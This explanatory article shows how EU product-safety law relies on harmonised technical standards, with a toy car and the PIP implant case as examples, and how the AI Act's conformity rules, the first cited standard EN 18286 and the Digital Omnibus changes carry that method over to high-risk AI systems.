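# EU product-safety standards as the model for the AI Act

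## How EU product-safety law uses technical standards

The European Union divides the work of regulating toys, lifts, medical devices and a couple of dozen other product groups between legislators and private standards bodies. Legislators set the results a product must achieve, for instance that a small child cannot choke on it. Standards bodies then specify the dimensions, test forces and measuring methods. A manufacturer who follows their standard is presumed to comply with the law. The common rules behind this method have been called the New Legislative Framework (NLF) since 2008, and in 2024 the EU extended them to artificial intelligence in its AI Act. They were developed for physical goods, though, and a wooden toy is the easiest example of how they work.

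### Trade barriers and the New Approach

The method began as a response to a trade problem. Each member state had its own technical rules, so a product that was legal in France could be illegal in Germany because German rules required a different test or material. The first remedy, known as the Old Approach, was to replace the national rules, product by product, with equally detailed European ones. According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), this was very unwieldy because until 1986 every government had to agree to every text.

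In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a case about blackcurrant liqueur, the EU's Court of Justice held that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to all the others. A state could keep it out only for a legitimate public reason and by proportionate means. The ruling also led officials to conclude that European legislation needed to contain only essential requirements, since a country could turn a product away only for failing one of those.

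On 7 May 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted the New Approach, under which legislation would state the essential requirements and standards would provide the technical specifications. Using the standards would stay voluntary, but products made to them would be presumed to meet the law.

The rest of the system took more than twenty years to build. Governments did not trust each other's testing laboratories, and so would not trust each other's products. In 1989 and 1990, the Council therefore added a common menu of procedures for checking products before sale. About 27 directives came to use elements of the New Approach, compared with about 700 traditional ones, but the 27 were broad enough to cover entire industries.

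On 9 July 2008 the EU gathered all this into the New Legislative Framework (NLF). One half, Regulation 765/2008, is directly binding. It defines the CE marking and sets the rules for accrediting the organisations that check products. The other half, Decision 768/2008, is a template of definitions, duties and procedures. It isn't binding by itself, but the EU institutions have promised to use it, as far as possible, in each new product law. Regulation 1025/2012 covers standard-setting. It defines the kinds of standard and lets the Commission request new ones from three European bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). A national government or the European Parliament can object to the resulting standards. The current regulation on market surveillance, the policing of products already on sale, dates from 2019.

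### A toy car from design to shop

Suppose a company wants to sell a wooden car for two-year-olds. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation is replacing, sets essential requirements, which are the broad results the toy must achieve. For example, no part of a toy for under-threes may be small enough to swallow or inhale. The directive doesn't specify how to meet these requirements, such as what diameter the wheels should be or which glue to use. The essential requirements are the binding part of the system, and drafters try to word them precisely enough for an authority to enforce them even where no standard exists.

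The detailed requirements for toys are in EN 71, a series of harmonised standards. Under its first part, a tester twists and pulls a toy's wheels with set forces, then checks whether anything that came off fits inside a small cylinder that represents a child's throat. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three European standards bodies has adopted at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. An ISO standard is not harmonised in this sense, however many countries use it. When the European bodies adopt an ISO text, only the European version can have legal effect.

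Even a harmonised standard gives the companies that follow it no special legal advantage until the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission checks the standard first, and may refuse to cite it or cite it with restrictions.

Once the standard has been cited, authorities must presume that a toy made to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements. If the toy car had a radio remote control, following EN 71 would not create a presumption that it met the law on radio equipment. The company must also actually apply the standard, because naming it in the paperwork is not enough. It must still analyse the toy's risks itself, because the toy may have a hazard that the standard's writers did not consider.

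Inspectors can rebut the presumption. If they find that the toy's wheels come off and choke children, they can act against it even though it passed every test, but they have to provide the evidence. If the action proves justified, the European Commission has to open an objection to the standard itself. The standard may then lose all or part of its citation and the legal effect that comes with it, though it still exists as a standard.

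Before a toy goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. The manufacturer is responsible for this, even when an outside organisation takes part. The 2008 Decision sets out eight procedures, modules A to H, which range from the manufacturer's own checks to a full quality system under outside audit. Legislators choose from these for each type of product. A toy company that has applied cited standards covering all the relevant requirements may carry out the whole assessment itself. Otherwise it must submit a specimen to a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated for outside assessments and notified to the Commission. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, which is not a regulator, and pays its fees.

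The company keeps the design, the risk analysis and the evidence of compliance in a technical file, which authorities can ask to see. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the toy, and then adds the CE marking to show that it has made this declaration. The Commission calls the marking "a key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. It is not an official approval or a mark of European origin, though many shoppers think it is. If the company used the standards throughout, perhaps nobody outside it has examined the toy.

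Public authorities mostly act after a product is on sale. National market surveillance authorities test products, order recalls and warn each other through an EU alert system, Safety Gate. In *European product act*, a 2026 paper for the European Parliament's research service, Ashton reports 4,671 Safety Gate alerts for 2025, of which toys made up 16 percent, second only to cosmetics. In spring 2025 authorities checked toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55 percent broke the rules, and laboratories judged 84 percent of the products they tested dangerous. Those figures are a poor guide to the average toy, because the authorities had chosen an area where they expected trouble. The number of checks may be more telling. In 2024 authorities checked 102 products for every million inhabitants, which is few for a system that lets goods onto the market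 on the manufacturer's word and so depends heavily on later checks.

### Why firms follow voluntary standards

The toy company is not legally required to follow EN 71. It could use an American standard or devise its own tests, but then it must show in more detail in the technical file how its method meets each essential requirement, perhaps with a deeper risk assessment or a line-by-line comparison with the law. For a toy, it must also pay a notified body for an examination that a competitor using the standard can skip.

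*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) concludes that firms which want to stay competitive have little real choice but to use harmonised standards. It draws on the opinion of an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, that proving compliance without these standards is a commercial risk no manufacturer would take. The opinion was given in a case about public access to standards. The Court itself counts harmonised standards as part of EU law.

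Following a cited standard is formally voluntary, but most manufacturers do so in practice, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. The people who write EN 71 therefore decide, for most purposes, how toymakers build toys. Some products have no cited standard, or one that covers only part of what matters, so their makers have to show in another way that they comply with the law.

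### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold CE-marked silicone breast implants worldwide. To save money, its managers filled some implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel that the safety standards required. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the decision to around 2000. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. Preliminary studies indicated that PIP's implants ruptured significantly more often than others, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed.

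Implants are a high-risk product, so PIP could not certify itself. It had hired a notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. The applicable procedure required TÜV Rheinland to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design dossier, and return periodically to check that PIP still applied the system it had described.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland assessed the design on paper and PIP's way of working, but it never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

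Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also said that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages for poor work.

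According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel off the books and forged invoices to show the expected amount of medical gel. An auditor might therefore have read every record without noticing anything wrong. A German appeal court reasoned much like this and rejected Schmitt's claim.

French judges were harder on the auditors. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed that ruling in 2018, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. One appeal court found that the auditors should have spotted mismatches in PIP's material accounts at their visit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation (2023) partly annulled that ruling because the appeal judges had blamed TÜV for CE markings going back to April 2001 while placing the start of the fraud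 at the end of 2002. But it upheld the main finding, that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. TÜV had argued that an earlier Paris ruling against it contradicted the Court of Justice.

The standards were sound on this point. PIP violated them, so its adulterated implants had no claim to the presumption of conformity. The assessment failed because a quality-system certificate shows only that a company has procedures that should yield good products if people follow them, and that an auditor found them in use on the day of the audit. Such a system helps against carelessness, because an honest firm with calibrated instruments and proper inspection records will catch more of its own mistakes.

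The certificate shows rather little about any single implant, because nobody has tested that implant. It is even less reliable when managers intend to deceive, since the auditor works largely from documents those managers produce. A public agency eventually caught PIP during an inspection in March 2010, after receiving information about possible problems the year before. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 now requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years.

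### Which interests the framework protects

The European Commission says that essential requirements deal with the health and safety of users, usually consumers and workers, and may also cover property, scarce resources or the environment. Gornet and Maxwell find that the framework's legal texts likewise prioritize safety, then health and, more rarely, the environment. Regulation 765/2008 adds consumer protection and security. They find no explicit mention of fundamental rights in any of these texts. Regulation 1025/2012 mentions health, safety and environmental protection, but not rights or ethical criteria. The 2019 market surveillance regulation allows authorities to stop goods that endanger "any other public interest", which could be read broadly to include rights, though the legislators did not say so explicitly.

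Some newer EU laws use harmonised standards for goals beyond physical safety. Two directives, one on public-sector websites and apps and the other on products and services, rely on such standards to improve access for people with disabilities. Here a standard can still describe features of the thing itself, such as whether screen-reading software can read a page aloud.

The Commission sets conditions for using the method. Legislators must be able to separate the essential requirement from the technical specification, the products must be similar enough to share requirements, and the hazard must be suitable for standardisation. Choking easily meets these conditions. People agree on what it is, it happens in much the same way across the EU, and a small metal cylinder can be used to test for it.

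## What the presumption of conformity covers under the AI Act

The AI Act applies the toymaker's method to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift, or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of the rules described here and postponed the main requirements, which will not apply to any provider before December 2027.

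### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

The essential requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which has eight articles:

- Article 8: the system must meet all the requirements below, in the light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: the provider must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: the data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for harmful biases in them.
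- Article 11: the provider must write the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: the system must automatically log events while it runs.
- Article 13: the system must come with instructions and be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system in use, and to override or stop it.
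- Article 15: the system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack to a degree that suits its purpose.

The Act's requirements are much less specific than the rule about small parts in toys. The Act sets no figure for how accurate a tool that ranks job applicants must be, or for how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently representative". Providers are supposed to find these details in the standards.

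### Article 40 and the limits of the presumption

Under Article 40(1), authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to a cited harmonised standard meets the requirements of Section 2, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows a cited standard on data quality gets a presumption of conformity with Article 10, but not with the human oversight requirements. If the standard dealt with representativeness but not bias, the presumption would cover only part of Article 10.

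The European Commission notes that, as with toys, the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities. This probably helps an AI provider more than a toymaker. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether a wheel comes off a toy car, but to show that a recruitment tool learned from unrepresentative data, an authority needs the data, the documentation and somebody able to analyse both.

Article 42 creates two presumptions that don't depend on standards. Systems whose training and test data reflect the setting in which they will be used are presumed to meet part of Article 10, and systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme are presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of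 Article 15.

Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build their systems on. But as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Developers of these models have a code of practice instead, which carries no presumption of conformity.

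### Common specifications

If suitable standards do not appear, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41. A system that follows them gets the same presumption, again only for the requirements they cover.

The Commission may adopt common specifications only if two conditions are met. First, it must have asked the European standards bodies for a standard and not received a satisfactory one, because no body accepted the request, or the standards missed the deadline, do not comply with the request, or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and none is expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult a forum of outside interests and put its draft to a committee of member states.

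The ground concerning rights departs from the framework's general texts by making weak treatment of rights a reason to bypass the standards bodies. Its reach is limited because, on the wording of Article 41, once the Commission has cited a standard for a requirement, it must withdraw the citation before it can replace that standard with common specifications. The time to object is therefore before citation, and Article 41 contains no test for how much attention to rights is enough.

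The first condition currently looks easy to meet. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Whether the second condition holds depends on how long a "reasonable period" is. In July 2026, the preamble to the Omnibus listed both standards and common specifications as late.

Common specifications are also a little less voluntary than standards, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

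### Three systems under Article 43

Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system before sale. The assessor depends on the type of system, and the effect of standards on who that is differs greatly between types.

For every use listed in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does the whole assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. These uses include ranking job applicants by their CVs, scoring borrowers and helping judges research the law. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against Section 2, then confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. No notified body takes part, whether or not the provider has used standards.

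Unlike a toymaker, the maker of the CV tool therefore does not save a notified body's fee by following standards. It still gains the presumption of conformity and a ready-made method, which may well be enough to persuade it to follow them, but the commercial pressure that Gornet and Maxwell describe should be weaker here.

A system that picks out faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database is a remote biometric identification system. The provider of a biometric system like this must choose between internal control and a notified body "based on the application of harmonised standards or common specifications", as the European Commission's *Article 43* summarises the rule. If the provider has applied these to show compliance with Section 2, it may assess the system without a notified body. It must use a notified body if there are no standards or common specifications to apply, if it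 applied the standards only in part, or if it did not apply common specifications that exist. It also needs one for the restricted part of any standard the Commission has cited with a restriction.

Once a full set of standards is in place, a company could put a face-recognition system on the market without any outside examination. Until then, a notified body must audit the company's quality management system and review the technical documentation. For systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority does this instead. The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of some systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, although notified bodies will carry out those assessments on its behalf.

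For the third case, suppose the toy company from the previous section releases a ride-on car with an AI system that brakes to avoid collisions. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The Omnibus narrowed this term, so a feature that only adds convenience counts only if its failure would endanger somebody. Under Article 43(3), the company follows the conformity assessment procedure in toy law, and the requirements of Section 2 become part of that assessment.

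Once the car has the AI brake, the company may assess it under toy law without a notified body only if it has applied the toy standards and also harmonised standards or common specifications covering *all* the requirements in Section 2. If there were cited standards for everything except human oversight, the company would still have to send the car to a notified body.

The 2026 version of Article 43(3) keeps the condition but adds that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because their product contains a high-risk AI system, if the sector's own law does not require one. The condition still seems to apply, even though the new sentence, read alone, seems to undo it. The preamble suggests a narrower meaning, that manufacturers may keep relying on standards to comply with both laws. The new sentence therefore seems mainly to clarify that the high-risk label does not itself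 take away the choice.

Other changes to Article 43(3) are more technical. The assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already work under a sector's law may assess AI requirements if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product's AI system also has a use listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product's conformity assessment procedure.

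### EN 18286, the first cited standard

By autumn 2026, these rules could be applied to one actual standard, EN 18286:2026. It describes a quality management system for AI providers, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records through which a company controls its work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the formal adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

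Under the October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to it and writes a strategy for meeting them. Management adopts a quality policy, assigns responsibilities and makes sure staff are competent. The provider then defines the stages of each system's life, from first idea to retirement, and sets procedures for design, testing, data management and documentation. It has to control its suppliers and any changes to the system. After sale, it monitors the system, reports serious incidents and corrects what went wrong.

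The draft uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with everything the AI Act requires of providers. This is one reason an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in the Act. A provider that already runs a quality management system under another law, as makers of medical devices do, can add the new requirements to it instead of building a second one.

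The main text of the draft includes requirements to address risks to fundamental rights. The annex on consulting affected people about their rights is only "informative", meaning it offers guidance that isn't required for conformity with the standard.

Annex ZA matches clauses of the standard with provisions of the AI Act, and the presumption of conformity can cover only those matches. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* shows that the standard mainly addresses Article 17. That article lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must contain, from a compliance strategy to rules on who is accountable for what.

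Much of what people might want from the standard falls outside the presumption of conformity. A provider can follow an excellent procedure for choosing training data and still end up with data that leave out half the population. As with PIP's audited quality system, good procedures do not show that any one product is good. The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability, but neither Article 17 nor Section 2 requires this of providers, so the presumption cannot cover it.

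Other parts depend on separate standards. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system of Article 9, for which CEN and CENELEC are writing EN 18228. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex on how it fits with the other harmonised standards. The title of its Annex ZA describes the requirements only as "aimed to be covered". The legal effect comes from the Commission's citation, which can cover less than the drafters intended.

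### Does the presumption extend to Article 17?

The Commission has cited this standard, but Article 40(1), read literally, gives no presumption of conformity for the standard's main subject, Article 17. For high-risk systems, the presumption covers the requirements in Section 2, which ends at Article 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers.

The literal reading has considerable support. Article 40(1) concerns AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas a quality management system belongs to an organisation. The European Commission linked the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 in the preamble to its 2025 standardisation request. The legislators amended Article 40 in 2026 without changing its first paragraph.

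There are also two arguments that a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. The first is that the Commission requested a quality management standard specifically for the AI Act and then cited it, which would be strange if citation had almost no effect. The second, stronger argument is that the Omnibus's addition to Article 40(2) mentions a presumption for the obligations in Section 3, which include Article 17, as well as for the requirements in Section 2. Its drafters evidently thought a standard could give a presumption for Section 3. But the added sentence only obliges the Commission to request standards, and does not itself require an authority to presume anything.

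The broader reading fits the purpose of the system better, and authorities may well adopt it without much discussion. But a provider that relies on it has a weaker legal position than a toymaker using EN 71, at least until legislators amend Article 40(1) or the Court of Justice settles the point. Certified procedures would still be useful evidence of compliance with Article 17, even without a formal presumption.

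The puzzle makes little difference to the assessment procedures in Article 43. Both options that depend on standards refer expressly to the requirements in Section 2, so applying EN 18286 does not make either available, even on the generous reading. A face-recognition provider with a perfect quality management system would still need a notified body, and so would the maker of the ride-on car.

On 21 October 2026, the latest date for which the European Parliament reports their status, all the other requested standards were still under development. No cited standard was dedicated to risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Technical documentation, which Article 11 covers, is not a separate subject among the ten on which the Commission requested standards. The draft of EN 18286 contains a clause on product documentation that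 may be meant to fill this gap. The gap matters because manufacturers like the toy company can assess their own products only if standards or common specifications cover every requirement in Section 2.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was needed because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are still missing.

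Many systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit on the market before that date is enough to cover the whole type and model, so a provider that sells its first copy of a CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

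The new sentence in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request joint standards "without undue delay" for companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product law. The maker of the ride-on car could then follow one set of standards for the toy and its AI brake. According to the preamble, however, these joint standards should build on harmonised standards already cited under each law, and in October 2026 EN 18286 was the only one cited under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duty in the AI Act can be limited.

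The Omnibus treats machinery differently, moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, the list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act, Article 17, and the rules on keeping logs, monitoring systems after sale and reporting incidents.

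Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, a machine with high-risk AI that complies with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act will be presumed to meet these new machinery requirements. Because the requirements must reflect Article 17, EN 18286 could give a maker of industrial robots a clearer presumption of conformity than it gives the provider of a CV tool, for whom the standard was written.

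## CEN-CENELEC's role and who answers for its standards

CEN wrote the toy standard EN 71, and CEN and CENELEC together wrote EN 18286. Both organisations are private associations and not part of the EU. Their members are national standardisation bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany. Both organisations usually charge for copies of their standards.

### Who writes the AI standards

In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21. An engineer at a recruitment-software company in Lyon who wanted a say in its work would first join AFNOR, France's national standards body, with the employer paying the membership fee, and then ask to join one of JTC 21's working groups. Other experts come from universities and public bodies, or work for themselves. The experts write the drafts, but only national bodies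 such as AFNOR vote on them at the European level.

Four EU-funded interest groups also take part: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. They can comment on drafts but have no vote.

Many European standards begin as international ones. Agreements with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) allow CEN and CENELEC, respectively, to adopt international standards instead of writing their own. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33 percent of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73 percent of CENELEC's from IEC. An existing international standard normally takes precedence unless it cannot satisfy the Commission's request.

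The exception matters more than usual for AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) rules out international texts that do not fit the Act's definitions and purposes or EU values. ISO/IEC 42001 failed this test partly because ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with how likely and how severe a harm is.

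### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission adopts a standardisation request, and CEN and CENELEC decide whether to accept it.
2. Experts in a working group write a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN" until it becomes a standard.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, known as the enquiry, and cast a first vote on it.
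4. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies approve or reject it in a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and the law.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

If the European Parliament or a member state objects after citation, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

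### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It covered ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The deadline was April 2025, but by September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays.

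Some of the trouble was in the drafts themselves. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and, according to the European Commission, found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one was meant to cover.

On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with M/613, which kept the ten subjects but followed the final text of the Act. M/613 set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later, and CEN and CENELEC also missed it. The request expires on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards are not ready by then, the Commission will presumably have to extend it or issue a third request.

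In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up work on the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

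The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A national body might vote yes at the enquiry expecting the committee to fix a weak clause, then find the clause unchanged in the published standard. If the Commission cited that version, providers following it would get the presumption of conformity before a revision fixed the clause. But the fast track still includes public comment, and it is not open to drafts that the national bodies reject at the enquiry.

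CEN and CENELEC described the measure as exceptional and temporary. CEN now plans a similar change for its standards generally. Under *Improving the EN Development Process*, CEN will by default publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry and hold a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes afterwards. CEN is phasing in the changes from the last quarter of 2026.

EN 18286 itself seems to have gone through the formal vote. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A standards catalogue lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's approval that month.

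The other important drafts are further behind. In September 2026 Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18228, on risk management, and the first part of prEN 18229, on trustworthiness, as under development. The European Parliament reported that prEN 18284, on datasets, was also unfinished on 21 October. That left little more than two months to meet the fast track's target.

Portail Qualité counted 18 documents that JTC 21 had published and 35 that it was developing. One of the published standards, EN 18274, sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists, a subject the Commission had not requested.

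### What the Court of Justice has decided

In three cases, the Court of Justice has had to work out how far EU law applies to the work of private standards bodies.

In *Fra.bo* (2012), DVGW, a private German association, had withdrawn an Italian company's certificate for its copper pipe fittings. Without a certificate, the company could hardly sell the fittings in Germany, where the law presumed that certified products complied. The Court held that the EU's rules on free movement of goods apply to a private body in DVGW's position. It did not decide whether DVGW's test was justified. Gornet and Maxwell cite the case to show that harmonised standards can be mandatory in practice. The case supports them only by analogy, because DVGW was applying a German standard, not a harmonised one.

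In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The stone was supposed to meet a harmonised standard. The Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so the Court may interpret it. It relied partly on the standard's legal effects and the Commission's control over how it was drawn up. The Court also held that Irish law, not the presumption of conformity, determined whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale.

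In this ruling, the Court said it could interpret measures that implement EU law even when a body outside the EU institutions had adopted them. It did not decide whether anyone could ask a court to annul a standard. Gornet and Maxwell read the ruling as treating harmonised standards as acts of the EU institutions, which goes further than what the Court said.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them from the EN 71 toy series. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, and it remains unclear whether the Commission must publish them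 all or only release them on request.

Advocate General Medina had gone further in her non-binding opinion of June 2023. She advised the Court to regard the Commission as the institution that adopts harmonised standards, with CEN and CENELEC only preparing them. The judges agreed with her about access and accepted that other ways of proving compliance may be difficult or even impossible in practice, but they did not adopt her view that the Commission is the standards' author.

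In its 2024 judgment, the Court described only one of the four standards, a test for nickel, as plainly mandatory, because the EU's chemicals regulation requires companies to use it. The other three have legal effects, but a company may comply with the law without using them. The judgment therefore does not quite support Gornet and Maxwell's conclusion from these cases that harmonised standards are "the equivalent of a legally binding regulation", although the distinction may matter little to a small company that cannot afford to devise its own method.

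### Is a private committee entitled to write these rules?

Gornet and Maxwell argue that CEN and CENELEC lack the democratic legitimacy to write rules about fundamental rights. Industry leads most standards work, so the companies that will have to follow the rules help write them. People affected by AI systems, such as rejected job applicants, have no role.

The European Commission disputes this picture of JTC 21. It cites a survey, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission has no official statistics, the membership list does not show whom experts work for, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A head count also would not show who drafts the text. A company that pays three people to attend every meeting will probably have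 more influence on it than a charity whose one expert has a day job.

The Commission's better argument is that the committee needs members from industry. People who have never built a logging system are unlikely to write a good standard for one, and the companies that will use the standards know which tests they can carry out. This justifies giving industry a large role but doesn't settle how large it should be.

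Money is an obstacle for everyone else, because joining a national body costs a fee and the work takes years. To make participation more balanced, the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants in an average year, and SBS €1.65 million for particular projects. These sums cover all their standards work, from toys to lifts, so only part goes to AI. The Commission says the grants offset most of the groups' costs, but admits that the length and expense of the process still hold them back.

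Even so, most of these groups take an active part in JTC 21. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, SBS convenes the one responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly observes. Their position is weaker in international standards work because groups such as ANEC have no official right to take part in ISO and IEC, as Gornet and Maxwell point out. When CEN adopts an ISO text, consumer groups may not get a proper say until others have made most of the decisions.

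Expertise in fundamental rights is a separate problem, since a balanced committee could still include nobody who knows discrimination law. M/613 requires CEN and CENELEC to gather this expertise and to report on how they have kept the standards in line with rights law. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights both take part in JTC 21. Their presence helps, although they can only comment and have no vote.

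The Commission also relies on its power to write the request and to decide whether to cite the resulting standards. In between, seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that the final check can be comprehensive, because the Commission lacks the staff and technical means. For the AI standards, it chose to use its own experts instead of the outside consultants it often employs. The February 2025 review suggests that these experts do find faults.

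By its own account, the Commission can reject a standard that does not meet the law or the request, but it may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. Some of these technical choices are also choices about values. Suppose two ways of measuring accuracy would both satisfy Article 15, but one hides more mistakes about older applicants. The committee would choose between them, and the Commission would have little ground to object.

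The checklist for the Commission's review was designed for ordinary products. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. That suits standards for ordinary products better than EN 18286, which covers how a company organises its work.

Parliament and the member states have less power than the Commission at this stage. They can start the objection procedure after citation, but neither can veto a standard. An objection can prompt a formal review and put political pressure on the Commission. This provides some accountability, but companies may already be relying on the standard by then.

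### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It said a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

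The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not hold the information. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission does not receive agendas and minutes directly. This is a little odd, because several Commission officials can log in to JTC 21's folders and attend the meetings.

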